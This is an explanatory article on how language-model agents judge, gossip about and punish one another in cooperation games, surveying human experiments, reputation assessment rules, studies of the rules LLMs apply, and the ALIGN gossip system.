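# How language-model agents judge, gossip about and punish one another

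## The games, and what people do in them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a situation, chooses actions and writes messages, often over many steps and without a person approving each step. When several agents share work or resources, some may take more than they give. Researchers have begun to test whether agents can keep order without a central authority by judging, gossiping about and punishing one another, as people do in villages, markets and workplaces. Most of the experiments are small games with fixed payoffs, taken from economics and evolutionary biology. People have played several of these games in laboratories for decades.

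Suppose five agents, each working for a different firm, share a store of computing time that all of them should top up every week. Four do, but the fifth runs its jobs and adds nothing. The other agents can judge it by forming a verdict, such as "unreliable", from what they saw. They can gossip about it to agents that saw nothing, so that those agents turn down its requests. Or they can punish it, for example by giving up some of their own computing time to have its allowance cut. A third party is an agent that judges or punishes an act without being its doer or its victim.

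### Four games

In the donation game, which some papers call the donor game, one of two players, the donor, may give up c points so that the other gains a larger number, b. If c is 1 and b is 3, and every member of a group gives once and receives once, each ends up 2 points ahead. A member who receives once but never gives ends up 3 points ahead. But if all members refuse to give for that reason, they all stay at zero.

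Giving can still benefit the giver if it brings help later. Under direct reciprocity, players help those who have helped them before. Under indirect reciprocity, players help those known to have helped others, so the giver is repaid by someone other than the person they helped. Experimenters isolate the indirect form by never pairing the same two players twice.

Indirect reciprocity depends on players knowing how others have behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove that if only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, self-interested players never give in equilibrium, since later partners cannot tell whom to refuse. If everyone sees the record and the game has no end, giving can be sustained whenever γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later. In their game donors and recipients swap roles each round, so a donor in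 good standing who pays c now can expect b in the next round, worth γb today. With the numbers above, γ must be at least one third. If players know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to give in it, so nobody has a reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, cite a similar condition for incomplete information, qb > c, where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record.

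The public-goods game has a whole group act at once. Each of N players receives an endowment e and puts an amount g into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the total pool G by a factor m, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and splits the result equally among all players, whatever each put in:

payoff = (e − g) + m × G / N

In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and m = 1.6, a token put in the pool returns 0.4 to every player, so its owner loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same endowment and multiplier for groups of seven language-model agents. When all seven share one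 pool, a token returns only about 0.23 to its owner, which makes the temptation to free-ride stronger.

In the commons game, players take from a shared stock instead of contributing to one. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, the version most used with language models, in which agents fish a lake, graze a pasture or run polluting factories. The stock regrows, but it collapses for good if the group takes too much. In the fishing game of *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents choose their catches simultaneously, talk freely between harvests, and play for at most twelve months.

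Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month without depleting the lake, or 120 tons over a year. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake recovers only to 80, and all five have to cut back to 6 tons each in the second month to refill it before returning to 10. Over the year, the greedy agent catches 126 tons and the others 116 each, so the group catches 10 tons less in total. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent's catch for the year is 20 tons.

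The third-party punishment game is played only once, so players have no future rounds to consider. Player A has 100 points, player B has none, and player C has 50. A may pass up to 50 points to B. C sees the transfer and may then spend points to reduce A's holdings by three for each point spent. If A passes nothing and C spends 10, A is left with 70, B with 0 and C with 40. C gains nothing by this and will not meet A again, so a purely selfish C never spends points, and a selfish A who foresees that keeps everything. To make an equal split A's better option, C would have to be ready to spend 17 points on punishing an A who passes nothing, which would leave A with 49.

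In another version, C observes two players who each hold 10 points and can pass them to each other. The experimenter triples whatever they pass. Both players earn 30 if both pass and 10 if both keep. If only one passes, the one who keeps earns 40 and the other gets nothing. Here C's willingness to punish protects the players' joint gain as well as a fair division.

### Why punishing is itself a public good

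In the earlier four-player public-goods game with one free-rider, the free-rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than the 32 it would earn by contributing fully. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the free-rider, the others must spend more than 4 tokens between them to leave it worse off than if it had contributed. If one member spends 5 and the free-rider contributes fully from then on, each of the other three earns 8 tokens more per round, although only one of them paid for the punishment.

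Each of them would therefore rather someone else did the punishing, and if they all wait, nobody does it. This is second-order free-riding, which means benefiting from punishment while leaving others to pay for it. If the group also reshuffles after every round, the 8 tokens go to strangers instead of the punisher.

The donation game has a milder-looking form of the problem. Vallinder and Hughes describe players who help everybody, including those who never help. In a group made up only of these players and players who refuse to help free-riders, both types do equally well, because there are no free-riders to refuse. Nothing stops the indiscriminate helpers from becoming the majority, and once they have, free-riders can enter the group and exploit them. Whether a rule of judgment prevents this depends on its design.

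### What people do

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish others when they cannot gain from it. Their 112 students played the four-player game above for ten rounds with a chance to punish and ten rounds without. Some stayed in the same group ("partners"), while others moved to a new random group each round ("strangers"). After seeing the contributions, a player could assign points to the others. Each point cut the target's income from that round by a tenth, and the punisher paid 1 token for one point, 9 for five and 30 for ten. The experimenters hid identities and shuffled the display so that nobody could build a reputation. If all players were selfish and expected the others to be selfish too, the chance to punish should have changed nothing.

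It changed contributions a great deal. The figures are mean contributions out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed everything, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Partners received more punishment the further they fell below their group's average contribution, and those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average received 6.8 punishment points. Some sessions ran the two conditions in reverse order, and contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible.

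Higher contributions don't always mean higher earnings, though, because each act of punishment reduces the income of both the punisher and the punished. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this difference. The study varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat, and compared games that differed only in whether punishment was available. Across 360 conditions and 7,100 participants, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. Earnings were measured on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes fully, without rewards or penalties. On that scale, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the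 first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was only borderline statistically significant.

Results varied widely around the averages. In one setting of the second wave, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another they rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of the direction of the change, but the features also interacted. For instance, how much a longer game helped depended on whether the group could talk. A result from one set of parameters is therefore weak evidence about another, in games among agents as much as in games among people.

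Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to join a community whose members could punish one another, using seven groups of 12. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. In each of 30 rounds, players first chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then played a public-goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Members of the sanctioning community also received a second endowment of 20 tokens, which they could use to reward or punish others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

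In the original study, only 37 percent chose the sanctioning community in the first round, and its members earned less at first, averaging 36.7 against 42.6 in the other community before round 5. By the last round 93 percent were in it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens, against 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 against 41.9. A short trial could therefore end while the sanctioning community is still earning less. Only about a fifth of its high contributors punished others, so a minority bore most of the cost of enforcement.

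Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants ended in the sanctioning community, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than other participants. The results went in the same direction at all seven sites, but the sites were all European and used the same prices.

How players punish varies with where they come from. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, with ten rounds that allowed punishment and ten that did not. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In every city, players punished those who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they punished equal or higher contributors just as hard. The study counts any punishment of an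 equal or higher contributor as antisocial punishment.

With punishment available, mean contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Compared with games without punishment, contributions rose from 4.9 to 14.1 in Melbourne but fell from 7.6 to 6.9 in Riyadh and from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no significant difference. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge is a likely cause of antisocial punishment, since people punished in one round handed out more of it in the next. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging, though this is only a correlation across 16 cities. Allowing penalties doesn't ensure that they fall on the right players, so a designer can learn little from a count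 of punishments without breaking it down by target.

Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, had 265 Americans play four rounds of an online public-goods game, with new partners in every round. Each player had 10 points, and any points put into the shared pool were doubled. Some players could send free notes about a group member to that person's next partners, some could spend one point to take three from another member, some could do both, and some could do neither.

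| | Mean contribution (of 10) | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 6.4 | 55.9 |
| Gossip | 7.4 | 64.3 |
| No punishment | 6.6 | 65.0 |
| Punishment | 7.2 | 55.2 |

Gossip had a borderline effect on contributions (p = 0.051) and punishment had no significant effect, but both clearly affected earnings. Players who could only punish earned about 15 points less than those who could do neither, and about 13 less than those who could do both. All participants then played a trust game, in which one player sends points, which are tripled, and the other decides how many to return. Those who had been able to gossip sent more (7.9 of 10 points, against 6.4) and returned a larger share (40 percent, against 32), although they could no longer gossip.

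The comparison somewhat favors gossip. Four rounds is about how long the sanctioning communities of Gürerk and colleagues lost money, and punishment in the online game only began to raise contributions in the last two rounds. Notes were free, and the players had little to gain by lying about people they would not meet again. Agents that compete for the same work may have a reason to lie about one another.

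### The builder's choices

Someone who sets up a group of agents has to choose a rule of judgment, a channel for verdicts and a penalty, roughly in that order. The rule comes first because it determines what counts as a violation and what the agents have to observe. One early question is whether refusing to help a known free-rider should count against the agent that refuses. The channel determines who hears a verdict, in what form, and whether the accused can answer. Choosing a penalty means deciding how much the punisher gives up to impose it, how much the punished agent loses, and whether refusing to deal with that agent is already enough.

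The choice of model comes after these, since models respond differently to the same payoffs. The last step is to check whether penalties fall on violators, whether they are in proportion to the offence, and what the group does when a member lies.

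## Choosing the rule by which agents judge

An assessment rule turns an observed act into a reputation. In the standard theory, an agent's reputation is either good or bad, and others help the agent only if it is good. It is uncontroversial that helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. When the recipient is bad, refusing may be selfishness or a deserved penalty, and helping may be kindness or support for a free-rider. Each of these two acts can be judged good or bad, which gives four possible rules. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) tabulates them as follows.

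| Rule | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

### One refusal under four rules

Suppose agent C, which has a good reputation, asks B for an hour of computing time and B refuses. B now has a bad reputation under all four rules. Later B asks A for an hour, and A refuses because of what B did to C. Theorists call A's refusal a justified defection. Agent D is watching and will soon have to decide whether to help A.

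Under image scoring, A becomes bad for refusing B, since only the act counts. D then refuses A and becomes bad too, and the next agent refuses D. B may not have meant to refuse C, because a crash looks the same from outside. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) describes this chain as the reason image scoring cannot maintain cooperation once agents make mistakes. A could protect its reputation by helping B. If A loses 1 point by helping and later gains 3 from a good reputation, it comes out ahead, but then B has lost nothing by refusing C.

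Under shunning, A becomes bad whether it helps B or refuses, so it may as well refuse and save the point. Anyone who meets B becomes bad, and so does anyone who then meets A.

Under simple standing, A stays good after refusing B, and D helps A while B gets no help. But A would also have stayed good by helping B, so the rule does not stop indiscriminate helpers from spreading and letting free-riders in. Stern judging removes that weakness because A stays good only if it refuses B. However, an agent that has not heard about B and helps in good faith becomes bad.

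### What the leading eight have in common

The evolutionary theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a larger set of rules, in which the verdict may also depend on the donor's own standing. The act, the recipient's standing and the donor's standing each take one of two values, which gives eight situations and 256 possible rules. Pairing these rules with the 16 ways a donor can act on the two standings gives 4,096 candidates. Eight of them, known as the leading eight, keep cooperation stable despite errors if all members share the same record of reputations. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derived the full set of stable rules for shared records mathematically and reproduced the eight.

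The leading eight agree on these verdicts:

- A good donor that helps a good recipient stays good.
- Any donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good, and is expected to refuse.
- A bad donor that helps a good recipient becomes good again.

Three verdicts remain open: those on a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient. Each verdict can be good or bad, which makes eight possible rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of these that ignore the donor's own standing. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because under both, A is judged bad for refusing B.

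Ignoring the donor's standing creates a loophole. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) points out that under stern judging, an agent with a bad reputation can restore it without giving anything up, by refusing to help another bad agent. Simple standing also allows this. Four of the leading eight rules prevent it by keeping such an agent bad until it helps someone, and two of those four require the recipient to be good.

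### When agents disagree about a reputation

If each agent keeps its own record and sometimes misreads what it saw, two agents can hold different opinions of the same recipient. The rule determines whether the disagreement spreads. Suppose X thinks B is good and Y, by mistake, thinks B is bad, and both watch A help B. Under simple standing, both conclude that A is good, so they still disagree only about B. Under stern judging, X concludes that A is good and Y concludes that A is bad. They now disagree about two agents, and will disagree about a third as soon as they see someone help A or refuse to.

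In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) calculated what this leads to under all 16 rules that depend on the act and the recipient's standing. In their analysis, each observer misjudges with a small probability e, independently of the others.

- Stern judging breaks down at any error rate. Every agent ends up good in the eyes of half the population, and so does an agent that never helps, so free-riders can take over.
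- Simple standing can be stable, and agents then help in about 1 − 2e of encounters, or 96 percent if e is 2 percent.
- Shunning can be stable in a narrow range of conditions, but agents help in only about e of encounters.
- Image scoring never holds out against all rival rules.

With an error rate of 10 percent, simple standing persisted when help was worth three times its cost. Image scoring replaced it when help was worth 1.1 times its cost or less, and a rule that calls everybody good replaced it at 20 times or more. Agents that help everybody without judging are harder for simple standing to keep out. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that, when errors are rare, it does so only if help is worth less than twice its cost.

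This trade-off depends on how a rule judges a good donor that helps a bad recipient. Approving of such help stops disagreements from spreading but lets indiscriminate helpers invade the population. Two of the leading eight rules take a middle course by counting help to a bad recipient against a good donor but in favor of a bad one. Their cooperation rate is about 80 percent, and they are stable over a wider range of benefits. If helping a bad recipient always counts as bad, as under stern judging, agents help at most half the time.

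Stern judging also fails when agents pool their opinions. In *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, Mun, Le and Baek (2024) let members average their opinions of one another. Of the leading eight rules, only the four that approve of a good agent's help to a bad one kept cooperation stable. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) analyzes competition between groups that use different rules under private judgment. Simple standing, which also approves of such help, generally beats the other rules, especially when the recipient gains much more from help than the helper loses.

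### The rules that models apply unprompted

If a builder doesn't specify a rule for judging, the agents will still apply one, because a language model asked for a verdict will usually give it. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) extracted the rules of 21 models, from Llama 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each prompt, they told the model a short story about two people it knew, including whether it had thought well or badly of one of them, the recipient. The second person then either helped the recipient or didn't, and the model had to call that second person "good" or "bad".

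Combining five phrasings, 16 names from four world regions and nine situations gave 10,800 versions of each of the four cases, or 43,200 prompts in all. In some versions the recipient needs help, and in others they need money to eat. A model's rule can be described by four numbers, the share of "good" answers it gives in each case.

The models broadly agree on how to judge a donor when the recipient is good. Nineteen of them always approved of helping, and the other two did so in 96 and 85 percent of answers. All except Llama 2 7B condemned most refusals to help. The table gives the percentage of answers that called the donor good in the other three cases, for 13 of the models.

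| Model | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0 | 100 | 3 | image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 96 | 14 | image scoring |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 100 | 30 | image scoring |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 100 | 31 | image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 100 | 62 | simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 84 | 68 | simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 100 | 69 | simple standing |
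| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 97 | 73 | simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 62 | 70 | none |
| Grok 2 | 0 | 72 | 51 | none |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 | 46 | 1 | between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 27 | 83 | stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B | 85 | 100 | 84 | nearly everyone is good |

In most families, the larger and newer models more often excuse A for refusing to help B, which moves them from image scoring toward simple standing. But a model's family is a poor predictor of the rule it follows. The two Claude models differ by 48 percentage points on a justified refusal, and the Llama models differ on almost everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Phi-4 and Llama 2 13B gave many answers that the researchers could not score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, mostly when the donor had refused to help, so their figures cover only the cases they judged.

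Details that should not matter changed the verdicts. Averaged over all models, changing the gender or apparent origin of the names changed verdict rates by up to almost 10 percentage points. A woman who refused a man got a good verdict more often than a man who refused a woman. The situation had a larger effect, as models were almost 40 percent less likely to excuse someone for refusing a bad recipient when the story named a concrete need and spelled out the costs and benefits.

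Pires and colleagues then added one sentence of guidance to the prompts for four of the models. Telling a model that its opinion could affect others' choices, and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, moved its verdicts toward image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro's approval of helping a bad recipient rose from 62 to 87 percent of answers, and its approval of refusing to help one fell from 70 to 44 percent. Asking Phi-4 what it would have done in the donor's place raised its approval of justified refusals from 53 to 84 percent. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did lowered its approval of helping a good recipient from 85 to 2 percent, so that it disapproved of almost every donor.

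### What these rules would do to human cooperation

Pires and colleagues simulated 100 people playing the donation game to predict what happens when people let a model judge for them. The simulated people accepted the model's verdicts without question. Each person always helped, never helped or helped only those judged good, and tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. When the record was shared, errors occurred in 1 percent of cases and help was worth five times what the helper gave up, people helped in about 96 percent of encounters under stern judging. They helped in 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning.

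Most of the tested models judge by rules between image scoring and simple standing, with predicted cooperation rates of 50 to 75 percent. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest predicted rate because its rule is close to stern judging. GPT-4o has a lower rate than its resemblance to simple standing suggests, because it excuses one in five refusals to help a good recipient. These predictions all assume that people defer completely to a single model, which the study did not test on people.

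When each simulated person judges privately, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's rule falls to almost zero. Only rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, keep it at a moderate level. This conflicts with Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's finding that simple standing can survive private judgment but image scoring cannot. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki start with a population that already uses a rule and calculate whether a few dissenters can spread. Pires and colleagues fix the rule and let strategies change by imitation and chance, with help worth five times what the helper gives up. At that ratio, unconditional helpers can displace people who follow simple standing, which probably explains part of the difference.

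Both analyses give reason not to use stern judging when agents keep separate records. A builder can avoid the rest of the dispute by keeping one shared record or having agents pass on their verdicts as gossip. In Pires and colleagues' formula for gossip, 37 percent of disagreements remain if each person copies someone else's opinion once on average, and 5 percent remain after three rounds of copying.

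### People often withhold judgment

People also hesitate to judge the case on which the models disagree. In the study by Yamamoto and colleagues, three groups of 200 Japanese participants rated a donor on a scale from 3 to 15. One group read about a restaurant worker asked to take over a colleague's night shift, another about a neighbor asked for advice, and the third about players in a giving game. The table shows the median ratings.

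| | Restaurant | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped good | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused good | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped bad | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused bad | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Refusing to help a bad recipient scored 9, the midpoint of the scale, in all three settings. The ratings clustered there rather than splitting between approval and condemnation. A later experiment, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, gave reputation three levels and found a similar pattern. Helping raised a donor's reputation by one level and refusing generally lowered it by one, but refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged.

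*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposes a rule of this kind called Staying, under which a donor's reputation stays the same whatever it does to a bad recipient. A builder can adopt the rule by adding "no change" to the allowed verdicts. In the example, A would keep its good reputation after refusing B, and a bad agent could not regain a good reputation by refusing another bad agent.

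### Verdicts in groups of three

Agents that share a pool act toward several others at once, some of whom may be good and some bad. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched all 262,144 combinations of rule and strategy for a three-player public-goods game. The researchers sum up the principle shared by the 128 most robust combinations as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Everyone should contribute when both other players are good. When exactly one of them is bad, a good player should withhold its contribution and keep its good reputation. How a player is judged when both others are bad hardly matters, because such groups are rare while most players cooperate.

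Between September and December 2025 they put these cases to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 queries for each combination of act and reputations. In the basic prompt, they described the model as an "assessment engine" and told it to weigh the players' status and the possible costs and benefits. They then gave it the player's status, how many of the other two players were good, and the action. To avoid loaded words, the researchers called the actions X and Y, where X meant to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome". They asked "Is this action acceptable?", and the model had to answer 1 or 0 with a reason of at most 15 words.

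Two longer prompts included background. One described the main features of the leading eight, for inspiration only. The other gave the aim, which was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and added that refusing to help players with a bad status can be acceptable.

| Act | Verdict a robust rule needs | Basic prompt | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good player holds back, one co-player bad | good | mostly bad | good in a minority of runs |
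| Player holds back, both co-players bad | either | mostly bad | good more often |
| Good player contributes, both co-players bad | either | mostly good | good less often |

With the basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring. The added background changed their verdicts mainly on groups with two bad co-players, where the theory does not specify a verdict, and much less on groups where a lone free-rider has to be stopped. Replacing the labels X and Y with "cooperate" and "defect" did not fix this.

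The result also complicates the trend Pires and colleagues found, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than the models that had moved toward simple standing. One study uses everyday stories about named people and the other uses abstract players with status tags, so the format may explain the different results. Neither study tested the models a builder would deploy in late 2026.

Even a robust rule can leave almost everyone in a group with a bad reputation. In 12 of the 128 combinations, this happens when too few players have good reputations, because players with bad ones can hardly ever recover. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, it happened only when observers wrongly judged players bad more than about 20 times as often as they wrongly judged them good. A builder can guard against it by letting a bad agent recover through helpful acts even when few good agents are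 left.

### Finding a model's rule before deployment

A builder can find out which rule a model uses by asking it to judge the four cases, written in terms of the actual job. For the agents that share computing time, one case would read: "Agent B is in bad standing because it refused a reasonable request. Agent A has now refused B. What is A's standing?" The test should use the same system prompt as the deployed agent, since Pires and colleagues changed verdicts with a single sentence. It should also vary the wording, the names and the size of the request. Repeating one prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes answers most repeatable, shows little about how the model will respond to other wordings. With 100 independent variants of each case, the margin of error on a rate near 50 percent is about 10 percentage points.

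The answer options should include "no change" and "cannot tell", and the builder should count refusals to answer separately. If the rule also depends on the donor's own standing, the four cases become eight. To cover groups, the builder needs at least one more case, in which a good agent holds back because a single partner is bad.

Agents that judge correctly may not act on their judgments, and a more discriminating rule brings no benefit if they cannot use the extra information. The builder should therefore also test how the agents play. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among model agents, found that agents cooperated slightly less when they received higher-order information about a partner's past than when they received a simpler record. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

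A builder can reasonably leave the rule unstated only if the model's verdicts are consistent and match what the builder wants. The builder needs an explicit rule if the model approves of justified refusals anywhere near half the time, if the agents run on different models, or if a bad verdict can cut an agent off from help. The rule should list the verdict for each case, because a general goal such as maximizing cooperation pushed models toward image scoring. The builder should then repeat the test, since neither study measured how faithfully models follow such a rule.

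On this evidence, the safest starting point is simple standing, with a bad agent's standing left unchanged when it refuses another bad agent. This rule protects agents that refuse free-riders and does not punish those that unknowingly help one. Stern judging may produce more cooperation, but only if every agent sees the same accurate record. Under either rule, the record must include the recipient's standing at the time of each refusal, so that agents can tell a justified refusal from free-riding.

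## Setting up gossip so that agents keep helping

A rule of judgment affects behavior only if verdicts reach the agents that will meet the judged agent next. When no two agents meet twice, verdicts can reach them only through gossip. Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) for this case, tested it on eight models from 2024 and 2025, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

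### A round of ALIGN

In every encounter, an actor does something, a witness sees it, and an audience of all the other agents learns of it only from the witness's message. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness, so the agent that reports the act is also the one that gained or lost from it.

Suppose agent A has to decide whether to pay 1 point so that agent B gains 5.

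1. A's action module is a call to the language model. Its prompt contains the rules, both agents' current points, A's memory of its own past rounds and the public log of messages. The model returns "cooperate" or "defect" with a short justification.
2. B sees what A did. B's gossip module, a separate call to the same model, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of fewer than 150 words.
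3. The message enters the log permanently, and every agent can read it.
4. Both agents reflect on how to increase their own payoff, and the reflections go into their private memories.
5. In their next encounters, with new partners, A receives and B gives.

When one agent kept refusing, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner chose criticism and wrote that such conduct "undermines trust and reduces potential gains for all".

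The prompts describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and contain no instruction to cooperate. But donors are told that the recipient will publish a lasting message about them, and recipients are told that the message may affect how others treat the donor. In the main tests, agents also received a hint about how to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. The agents therefore knew that reputation might matter, but had to work out whether it made helping worthwhile.

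### Why a donor would help

An agent that always helps, in a group where others do the same, alternates between paying c and receiving b. If it starts as a donor and weights each later encounter by a further factor γ, it expects

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

If an agent refuses instead, the recipient reports it and nobody helps it again. It then has no reason to help anyone either, so its payoff is 0. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b, the same condition as when everyone sees the record. With c = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 0.2. Helping gains 2 points in total at γ = 0.5 and about 198 at γ = 0.99, but loses about half a point at γ = 0.1.

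In this formula, γ applies from one encounter to the next. If an agent waits k rounds between giving and receiving, the condition becomes γᵏ ≥ c/b, where γ is now the weight per round. With γ = 0.9 and help worth five times its cost, reputation can sustain helping over a wait of up to 15 rounds. The wait may be longer than that in large groups whose members rarely interact.

Gossip can keep agents helping even if the group doesn't hear of every refusal. Suppose the group hears of a refusal with probability q and then never helps that agent again. By the same calculation, an agent does better by helping than by refusing if q is at least 1/3 when γ is 0.5, or at least about 1/20 when γ is 0.9.

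### Why gossip can fail

The recipient, B, gains nothing directly by reporting truthfully about A. Future donors look only at what others have reported about an agent, so B's message does not change how anyone treats B, and B will not meet A again. The equilibrium requires only that B not lose by telling the truth, and B does not. But if writing a message reduced B's payoff even slightly, B would do better to stay silent and rely on other agents' reports, which is a form of second-order free-riding.

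Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium, however high γ is. If every donor refuses no matter what the log contains, an agent that helps loses c and gets nothing back. The same happens if recipients write messages unrelated to what they saw, because donors then have no reason to read them. In either case, no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior.

Zhu and colleagues prove that helping can last, but the strategy in their proof has the same weakness as image scoring. If others have reported B, A must refuse to help B. B then truthfully reports the refusal, and A loses its good reputation. The proof does not cover this case.

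Simple standing would fix this, but in ALIGN the only witness to A's justified refusal is B, the agent with the bad reputation. Readers have to check the log for B's standing at the time of the refusal, so messages need a date or round number.

### What gossip changed

The main test used nine agents, c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

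| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, stated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |

In the open-ended game, every model helped more when agents could gossip. The lower averages are uncertain, because Gemini's 60 percent has a standard error of 22 percentage points and Qwen's 69 percent has a standard error of 24 points.

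Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the equilibrium hint, LLaMA's rate of helping fell from 94 to 58 percent and Kimi's from 73 to 46, while Gemini's rose to 91. Without reflection, Kimi and Qwen never helped, but Gemini's rate rose to 98 percent. Both DeepSeek versions, o4-mini and GPT-4o Mini stayed at 97 percent or higher in both tests. A component that makes one model help more can therefore have little effect on another or make it help less.

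Models that cooperated in one game did not always cooperate in another. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save 1 point by supplying a low-quality product, and buyers posted public reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent. Buyers also trusted sellers enough to order the more expensive customized version in 95 percent of cases, up from 8. With GPT-4o Mini, which almost always helped in the donation game, the share of high-quality products rose only from 0 to 13 percent, and average returns did not improve.

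### How long the "infinite" game lasted

The game without a stated end stopped after 36 rounds, the same number as the game with a stated end. Nine agents can form only 36 pairs, and the rules did not allow any pair to meet twice, so the game could not have continued. An agent could have worked out when the game had to end by counting the names in the log.

Each agent met the other eight once, giving four times and receiving four times, so a cooperation rate of 100 percent means that every agent helped four times. It remains unknown whether agents would keep helping over hundreds of encounters, or with a log too long for the model to use well.

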